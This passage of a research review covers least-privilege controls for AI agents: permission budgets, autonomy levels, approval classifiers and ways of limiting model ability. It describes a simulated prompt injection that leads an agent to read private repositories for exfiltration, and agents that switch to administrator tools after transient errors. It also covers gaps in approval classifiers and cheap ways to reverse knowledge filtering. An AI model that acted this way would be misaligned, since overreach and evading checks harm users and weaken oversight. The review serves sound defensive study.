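The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive. In the authors' example,

> h = 1 + 0.25 × (the sum of 2^(−m/30) over earlier requests)

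where m is the number of minutes since each earlier request, including refused ones. One request a moment ago adds 25% to the price of the next, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes.

The agent pays from a budget that holds up to 600 units in the example and refills at 5 units a minute. Between empty and full,

> change in budget per minute = 5 − cost rate

If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every lease. It accepts a new request only if the budget could cover all the leases for another ten minutes without refilling. Otherwise the request goes to the owner, who can approve it and add credit for that purpose.

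These rules limit the agent's total exposure, which is the power it holds above the baseline multiplied by the time it holds it:

> exposure ≤ starting budget + refill + credit added by the owner

An agent that starts with a full budget can therefore have an exposure of at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 over an hour, unless the owner adds credit. That is equivalent to write access to five repositories for the whole hour. If everything the agent can do goes through the issuer, the limit holds however the agent behaves, apart from any delay in revoking credentials. It does not limit harm, though, because a minute of reading counts the same however sensitive the file is.

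### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a short simulation, using numbers chosen to make its behaviour easy to see. The simulation is not evidence of how real agents would behave. The user maintains public repository A, contributes to public repository D and owns 48 private repositories. The baseline lets the agent read the issues in A and D. Strangers can write those issues, so the session starts with one of the three forbidden properties, and s is 1.5.

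At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. The agent leases read access, finds the fault, and leases write access at minute 46. Writing to a public repository gives it an outside channel, which raises s to 3. At minute 52 it publishes the fix and releases both leases.

| Minutes | Leases | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 6 × 1.5 × 1 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 6 × 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) | 84 |
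| Total | | | 93 |

If the agent had leased both for 20 minutes at the start, its total would have been 240 units, at 12 units a minute. Most of the saving comes from releasing the leases early. By the same formulas, the total for an agent that requested both at minute 40 and released them at minute 52 would have been 144 units, so waiting to request write access saved only the remaining 51.

At minute 90, the agent summarises the issues in D, one of which contains an attacker's instructions to gather the user's private code and make it public. Two minutes later, the agent starts asking to read private repositories, one every minute, and its budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. At minute 96, it tries to open a pull request on D, which the ceiling forbids. At minute 100, the remaining budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the issuer asks the owner. The agent's next 21 requests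 are added to the same question, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising issues. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

The ceiling prevented the theft, and the budget limited the agent to eight of the 48 private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each. The agent still read private code unrelated to its task, because the envelope covered every repository that any task might need. A wide envelope therefore leaves the agent over-privileged for most tasks, although using the surplus now draws on its budget. The attack also emptied the budget, so the next legitimate task might have had to wait for a refill or for the owner.

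The model has no performance requirement. The agent is useless if the budget is too small, and the prices have little effect if it is too large. Parkinson and colleagues suggest tuning the budget by replaying recorded tasks, so that harmless tasks rarely need the owner. A deployer who puts performance first could use the same recordings to find the smallest budget that still lets the agent reach p₀.

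The baseline can change too. The system proposes adding a permission if the agent has leased it in enough recent tasks, and removing permissions the agent no longer uses. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the work requires a permission but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

### Agents reach for more power after a failure

Any system that lets an agent ask for more authority relies partly on the agent asking for the right things. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario has three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, and any one of them can complete the task alone. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second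 call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools always work. The agent has five turns.

The main measure is how often an agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

Failures made models more likely to choose high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, the user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry, but the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

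Training models to refuse harmful requests did little to change this behaviour. One such method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful actions from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. None of these tasks is harmful, so learning only to refuse harmful requests does not teach a model to avoid over-privileged choices.

Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer low-privilege tools. They first trained the models on 1,994 example runs, then used reinforcement learning on 1,199 new requests. The reward was 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools alone and −1 for using a high-privilege tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and all three kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

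Tools failed in the same way in the practice scenarios as in the test scenarios, so the gains may not carry over to other situations. Tu and Tu's training had almost no effect on ToolPrivBench results until they added tasks modelled on the benchmark. The agent also received a reward of 0.3 for using a high-privilege tool after every low-privilege tool had failed, even though retrying any of them would have worked.

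### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

An agent might choose tools better if it knew how much privilege each one had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October on all 544 scenarios with eight models. They added a note to each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. They compared the note with no extra information, an instruction to follow least privilege, the note and instruction together, and an irrelevant note about the tool's response time.

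The privilege notes reduced over-privileged choices on every model that made them often enough to measure, by up to 19.3 percentage points. The irrelevant notes reduced them on none. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-397B:

| Condition | High-privilege tool used too early | High-privilege tool used at any point | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant notes | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
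| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With the notes alone, the model mostly tried each low-privilege tool once and then used a high-privilege one. ToolPrivBench's main measure doesn't count such cases, so it understates how often agents use power they don't need. On DeepSeek-v3.2, the notes reduced early use of high-privilege tools from 18.6% to 5.7% but raised their use at any point from 62.9% to 71.3%. On most models, the instruction was better at preventing high-privilege use altogether, probably because it told them to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level first.

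The notes don't have to be exact. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still made fewer over-privileged choices, with drops of 15 and 11 points on a subset of 100 scenarios. But an attacker who can edit the notes could steer the agent, so they should come from a source the agent's inputs can't change. The experiment had no budget or ceiling, so it tested only one part of elastic least privilege, the assumption that agents respond to visible costs.

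### Why a request is weak evidence of need

The low-privilege tools were always enough in these scenarios, but agents often acted as if they needed more authority, almost entirely because of temporary failures. With the failures turned off, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%. With them on, the models used one too early in 56.6% and 63.4%, respectively.

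The same errors can mislead a deployer whose agent doesn't overreach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It completed only 19.9% of scenarios, which might lead a deployer to conclude that it needed stronger tools. Telling it to follow least privilege and retry failed tools raised completion to 32.0% without giving it any more authority.

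Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tasks need a certain permission and that the agent always asks for it when they do. If it also asks in 40% of the tasks that don't need it, then

> P(needed, given a request) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 22%

With the invented costs used earlier, that is enough to justify access to the calendar (threshold 2.4%) but not to the salary database (threshold 80%).

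A performance-first search needs a test for when to stop adding authority. In the noise-reduction method for private data, that test is the analyst's own accuracy check. An agent that gets more authority whenever it asks has no such check, and a prompt injection can cause it to ask. The deployer therefore needs evidence other than the agent's request. If an error reports that a service is unavailable, the agent should retry with the same permissions. A refusal for lack of permission is better evidence, but it shows only that this call needs more authority, and the agent may be able to do the task another way without it.

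Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, uses the contract to decide whether to grant an agent more access. In one task, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program's interface code and carry it through to a second file. Under the contract, the agent starts with access to the interface code and its tests, and may request the second file. When it does, PORTICO finds the matching rule and issues temporary access. When the agent requests some packaging notes, PORTICO refuses because no rule matches. PORTICO doesn't treat the agent's explanation as authorisation for either request.

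This works only if the contract's writer anticipated the second file. If nobody foresaw that the failing build might involve another repository, PORTICO would refuse that request too, and a person would have to extend the contract. The writer still has to predict what the task might need, but that is easier than predicting what it will need. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write.

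### Approvals that outlast their reason

Authority that is minimal when a user approves it can be excessive by the next task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that several widely used coding agents keep approvals from earlier tasks. These agents then have more authority than the current task justifies, which makes some attacks more likely to succeed.

A lease ends a grant of authority after a set time, whereas PORTICO ends it when the work that justified it is finished, for example when the tests pass. PORTICO has to run the tests itself, because an agent could falsely claim to have passed them. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew a grant. Both completed all ten runs of one set of tasks. When the agent then tried to read a temporary file again, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other system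 allowed it in all ten.

Withdrawing access can also stop legitimate work. In another 42 runs on real software projects, the agent completed all 42 when it kept its grants and 31 when PORTICO withdrew them. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended access too early or gave no way to renew it, and to agents that didn't ask for it again.

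## How much should an agent do without approval?

A deployer can also reduce an agent's autonomy, by making it ask before it uses the permissions it has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback is the opposite case. Autonomy is therefore a separate quantity to minimise. (Parisel's "least autonomy", despite its name, concerns how far an agent's influence reaches.)

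### Scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same model and tools and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
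| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's views along the way. The user can comment or pause it but may not be able to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
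| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off. |

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools, then decides whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. A coding agent that asks before every command could be at the top of this scale and no higher than level 4 on the previous scale. A rule that limits agents to "level 4" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

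### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

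New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that, as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

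Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Automatic approval became the default after these sessions, so agents may now work unattended for longer.

### When approval stops being oversight

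In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence that they are. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

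Asking for more approvals can therefore reduce oversight, because each routine prompt makes the user less likely to read the next one. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

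Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions and took 142 seconds in total. In a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten to the user. That group blocked 53.9% of the same seven actions and took 120 seconds.

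A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some people in this group separately instead of at random, and some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

People do scrutinise some approval requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A plan shows what the agent intends to do as a whole, so it is easier to compare with what the user asked for than a single command is. But approving a plan doesn't help if the agent later departs from it.

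### Claude Code's automatic approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing them within the project normally need no check. For most other actions, the classifier, which is a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps text on a malicious web page from reaching the classifier directly.

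The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about only the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. The user is brought in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. It missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

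Newer results vary with the test. In August the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. On synthetic attacks designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. However, Tu and Tu cite an outside test from April, before the August improvements, in which up to 81% of excessive actions got through and 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. The classifier checks commands but not edits to project files, and an agent can sometimes make the same change either way.

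By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

### Two hundred actions, ten of them irreversible

Suppose a task takes 200 actions, ten of which can't be undone. In each run, one of those ten is harmful and is equally likely to come at any point. A quick approval takes eight seconds, about the average in Yan's first group. A reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. The table also includes a careful reviewer who spends a minute on each irreversible action and catches 60%, which is an assumption.

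| Policy | Reviewer time per task | Harmful actions caught in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200, quick review | 27 minutes | 8 |
| Ask about the ten, quick review | 1.3 minutes | 17 |
| Ask about the ten, careful review | 10 minutes | 60 |
| Ask about none, no other check | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about none, classifier with a 17% miss rate | 0 | 83 |

Asking for approval of every action takes 20 times as long as a quick review of the ten irreversible ones and catches half as many harmful actions. If reviewers' attention never declined, both approaches would catch the same number, and asking about every action would also catch reversible mistakes. The deployer also has to identify the ten correctly, because if the system treats two of them as reversible, careful review catches 48 harmful actions instead of 60.

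Adding human review to the classifier may help less than the table suggests. The testers refused only 5% (6 of 116) of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Reviewers and classifiers tend to miss the same commands, so a reviewer would need more time or better information than those testers had to add much protection.

### Why human time belongs in the requirement

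If performance means only the share of tasks completed, the least autonomy that suffices is almost always none. A user who directs every step, and takes over when the agent goes wrong, can finish nearly any task they could have done alone. That defeats the purpose of having an agent. The performance requirement should therefore limit how much human time H(g) a task takes and how long the user waits for the result, T(g):

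> minimise A(g), with P(g) ≥ p₀, H(g) ≤ h₀ and T(g) ≤ t₀

In the example, a limit of 15 minutes of human time rules out asking about all 200 actions but allows a careful review of the ten. Waiting for answers can matter even more. If the user takes five minutes to notice each question, 200 questions delay the task by almost 17 hours, while ten delay it by 50 minutes.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that could supply some of these numbers. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a success threshold, a standby user becomes steadily more involved, first giving approvals, then advice, until the agent passes. The test finds the least human involvement that suffices, which is the *most* autonomy the deployer could allow. A deployer who wants to grant the least autonomy has to keep adding human involvement until it reaches the limit on human time.

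Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds in 80% of tasks alone, 91% with approvals that take ten minutes, and 93% with consultation that takes 25. If the required success rate, p₀, is 90%, the assisted evaluation stops at approvals (level 4). A deployer with 30 minutes available could choose consultation (level 3) instead, but the extra 15 minutes are worthwhile only if the user notices more problems. If the user approves 95% of dangerous commands, the agent has nearly as much authority as one that never asks, whatever its official level.

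### Fixed limits or a track record

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, however good their performance record. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They examined how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy, but so do many risks. Actions that are safe separately can combine to do harm, and an agent that writes new code may find a way around a safeguard its designers thought sufficient.

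Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is good evidence for keeping a human check on catastrophic decisions, but those people had independent information, which a user who sees one line of code and an "allow" button usually lacks.

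Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could offset human error, and that more general AI could help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such systems too. Their argument is based on a survey of possible harms and benefits, so it doesn't show how often the harms occur or which levels below the top one allow too much autonomy. Feng and colleagues are more permissive and think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world, or when human intervention makes the results worse.

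The case for letting autonomy grow is based on experience. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from looser rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its objection to requiring approval for everything.

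The ability to intervene helps little if an agent deletes a database in two seconds. A record of approvals is also weak evidence that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. The record should show what the agent did and whether it caused harm. Like a test result, it applies only to the agent it describes. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that a change of model, tools or environment require a new certificate.

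An agent's track record can justify more autonomy for common, reversible actions much sooner than for rare, irreversible ones. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 irreversible actions are harmful, a deployer needs to observe about 3,000 in a row without harm. The agent in the worked example would take 300 tasks to reach that number. In Anthropic's data on outside customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. An agent with that mix would need about 375,000 actions to reach 3,000 irreversible ones, and its model would probably change long before then.

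A deployer can therefore give an agent more autonomy over reversible work as its track record grows, while keeping a fixed limit on irreversible work. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

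## Can a model's own ability be limited to what the task needs?

An agent that summarises GitHub issues has to read carefully and write clearly. It doesn't need to know virology or how to break into a server, but the model that runs it may know a good deal about both. Tighter permissions and more approvals leave that knowledge in place. A deployer who wants the smallest sufficient grant can therefore also try to cut the model's ability, in six ways:

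| Means | Effect on the ability | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Absent | Access to a larger model |
| Less reasoning effort | Unused | A higher setting |
| Fewer tools | Model unchanged, agent can do less | Another route to the same function |
| Weaker prompting | Unused | A better prompt |
| Removed knowledge | Absent if the model never learned it, often only hidden if developers removed it later | More training, or a text that contains the knowledge |
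| Restricted computation | Out of reach at that setting | A higher setting |

How much an unused ability matters depends on who can restore it. An attacker who plants text in a GitHub issue can't change the reasoning effort of an agent on a company's server if ordinary code controls that setting. But the planted text is itself a prompt, so weak prompting offers no protection against that attacker. Someone who downloads a model's weights can change the prompt and settings and retrain the model.

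### How much ability a test can miss

Withholding a good prompt can do little to limit a model's ability. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a simple step-by-step prompt raised accuracy on 100 problems by five percentage points for two older models and by two points for GPT-5, which solved 97% without it.

On harder work the gap can be much larger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), supporting software written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 0.275 across 72 runs, and every run beat its score without the software. Stronger models had less to gain from such software because they made fewer correctable errors.

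Instructing a model to perform badly is also a weak limit on its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such an instruction leaves the weights unchanged and that fine-tuning on a few correct examples can recover a hidden ability.

A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. If a small model scores 70% when p₀ is 80%, better supporting software might raise its score to 80%, and the deployer wouldn't need a larger model. But if the small model fails a test of some dangerous skill, an attacker might still elicit that skill with a better prompt. The deployer should measure task performance with the setup the agent will use, and dangerous abilities with the strongest elicitation available.

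### A dial inside the model

Rauba and colleagues' version of the performance-first problem minimises average internal computation. They divide control of a model among three components. Signals describe the request and perhaps the user's role. An allocator uses them to choose the setting g, and an enforcer applies that setting inside the model.

Their enforcer works on the matrices that a language model uses for most of its computation. It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, then uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

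> W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here b₁ is the first column of B, a₁ is the first row of A, and so on. When g is 1, the matrix can only produce multiples of b₁. When g is 2, it can produce any combination of b₁ and b₂ that a₁ and a₂ allow. Each higher setting, or rank, adds another possible direction and keeps the earlier ones.

Cutting an ordinary model's matrices in this way ruins its output, because the model was trained with all of them at full rank. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune it first. At each training step, they measure the error at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, then adjust the weights to reduce both.

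They tested the dial on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Its tasks were to judge whether brackets balanced, whether one string was longer than another, and whether a string contained a given sequence. The researchers set accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, and compared several allocators. One used a single fixed rank, the lowest that met the target on validation data. A stepwise allocator started every request at rank 128 and raised the rank while the model remained unsure of its answer. A third jumped straight from 128 to full rank. The table gives averages over the three targets:

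| Allocator | Brackets: accuracy | Brackets: average rank | Sequence search: accuracy | Sequence search: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 99% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 87% | 128 | 76% | 128 |
| One fixed rank | 91% | 469 | 92% | 597 |
| Stepwise | 90% | 240 | 89% | 291 |
| Jump to full | 90% | 315 | 90% | 859 |

Stepwise escalation used about half the average rank of the fixed setting, but it was one to three points less accurate and required running the model several times on uncertain requests. The allocators differed mainly at the two higher targets. On the string-length task, the lowest rank gave 96% accuracy, so escalation had nothing to improve.

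A low average doesn't limit what the model can do on any one request. The jumping allocator has only two settings, so its average of 859 on the sequence task implies that about 38% of requests ended at full rank. A harmful request could also reach full rank if it was difficult for the model, and an attacker could make it difficult on purpose. The deployer would therefore also need a ceiling on g for each user or type of request, which the design allows.

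### Suppressing one subject

Using a single control to limit a model's ability weakens it in every subject. To weaken one subject, Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank in selected parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Most single reductions had no significant effect, but a few lowered the score in a particular subject. The researchers then searched for combinations of up to nine reductions that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, and found several that worked. The search penalized combinations that lowered any other subject's score by more than one percentage point.

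These were exam questions on whole school subjects, and a real deployer would often need to separate abilities within a subject. For example, an agent for a fertiliser company needs chemistry, but not the chemistry of explosives.

Another experiment tested whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket question and write a poem about the moon. At ranks of 512 and above, the ability was unused but still there, since a simple classifier could recover the right answer from the model's internal activity nearly as often as the model normally gave it. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than chance, because the low rank had put the ability out of reach. But the allocators never went below rank 128, so they didn't use the settings at which the ability disappeared.

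Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated questioning can't recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises the setting, but elsewhere they concede that adaptive prompts or fine-tuning might recover it. The concession is easier to defend because they tested small models on simple tasks, and their classifier could have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

### Does a theorem rule this out?

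Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to such control, and cite a theorem by Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues from *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024). In the theorem's setting, a user wants an outside service to answer a question, Y, about a photo, such as whether the person in it is smiling. The user sends a processed version, Z, instead of the photo. Ideally, Z would reveal the answer and nothing else.

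Some leakage is unavoidable, because the answer itself may be correlated with other facts. Stadler and colleagues therefore measure only what Z reveals beyond Y. The leakage is at most γ if, for every other attribute S,

> Pr[guessing S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guessing S correctly from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ

They measure usefulness the same way, as the factor by which Z improves the chance of guessing Y. The theorem is that the usefulness of Z can't exceed its leakage. Suppose half the people in a collection of photos are smiling, and Z raises the accuracy of guessing who is smiling from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Then Z must also improve the chance of guessing some other attribute by a factor of at least 1.8, even for someone who already knows whether the person is smiling. This is true however the user produces Z.

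The researchers checked this on about 13,000 face photos. The internal features of a model trained to detect smiles also helped reveal whether a person was white. When they trained models to hide the attribute that leaked most, another attribute leaked instead.

The theorem assumes that the right answer is always somewhat uncertain, as it is when people label expressions. If the photo fully determines the answer, Z can be the answer itself and leak nothing beyond it.

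The theorem limits what shared data can conceal from whoever receives it. None of this proves that a model with one ability must have another, but it does bear on what data a deployer gives an agent. If an agent's task involves judgement and it receives processed customer records instead of the originals, the records will probably still reveal more than the task needs. A tool that returns only the final answer would reveal less.

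Useful and dangerous abilities may still be hard to separate, but experiments can test this. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that clean separation may be impossible when the two overlap heavily.

### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers can prevent a model from learning a subject by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

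Ten thousand steps cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing for an attacker who has suitable data and knows how to train a model. They also filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

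Filtering words and word fragments, called tokens, out of training data reduces a model's ability in a subject more than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

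How long the effect lasts also depends on the topic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing whole fields of science or engineering creates more durable limits than removing niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Missing data may not be the only reason filtered models relearn slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs can alter how fast it relearns, and that doing so changed the ranking of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

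A filtered model suits only one set of needs, and few deployers can afford to train another for every kind of task. Roland and colleagues' cheaper alternative, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared core only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The deployer then switches off the modules a task doesn't need.

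The researchers built an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off like a permission, so one training run gives 16 combinations. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and training the one model took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, but they measured only how well the models predicted text. They didn't test whether the separation survives the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

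### Unlearning and what it leaves behind

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. They cost less than retraining, but are usually easier to reverse. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that was 78.9% accurate on the material it was supposed to forget. One method reduced this to between 66% and 71%, depending on its settings, and one round of fine-tuning on the same material brought it back to about 77%. The paper also reports one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so permanent removal may be possible.

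Ordinary tests check only a model's answers, so they can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy the unlearned model's internal states into the original model. If the original can still produce the "forgotten" fact from them, the unlearned model still contained that knowledge. This measure was the most reliable of the 20 they compared.

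Unlearning can also make a model worse at the work its deployer wants done. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes models that gave worse answers to harmless questions because the questions contained words from the unlearned material.

Fine-tuning attacks matter most for models that anyone can download. An attacker who can only send text to a hosted agent can't retrain it, but can supply the missing knowledge in that text. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given the relevant passage. A web search tool could therefore restore much of the knowledge that filtering removed, so the deployer has to choose the model and its tools together.

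The same weakness could be useful to a provider that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that the model can open only for trusted users. The provider could then grant access to that knowledge for one task and withdraw it afterwards.

### Sending easy work to weaker models

A deployer who can't alter a model can still choose a smaller one, but the suitable size depends on how complex the task is. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) compared agents built on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest agent succeeded about 90% as often as the largest on the simplest tasks, but only about 21% as often on the most complex ones.

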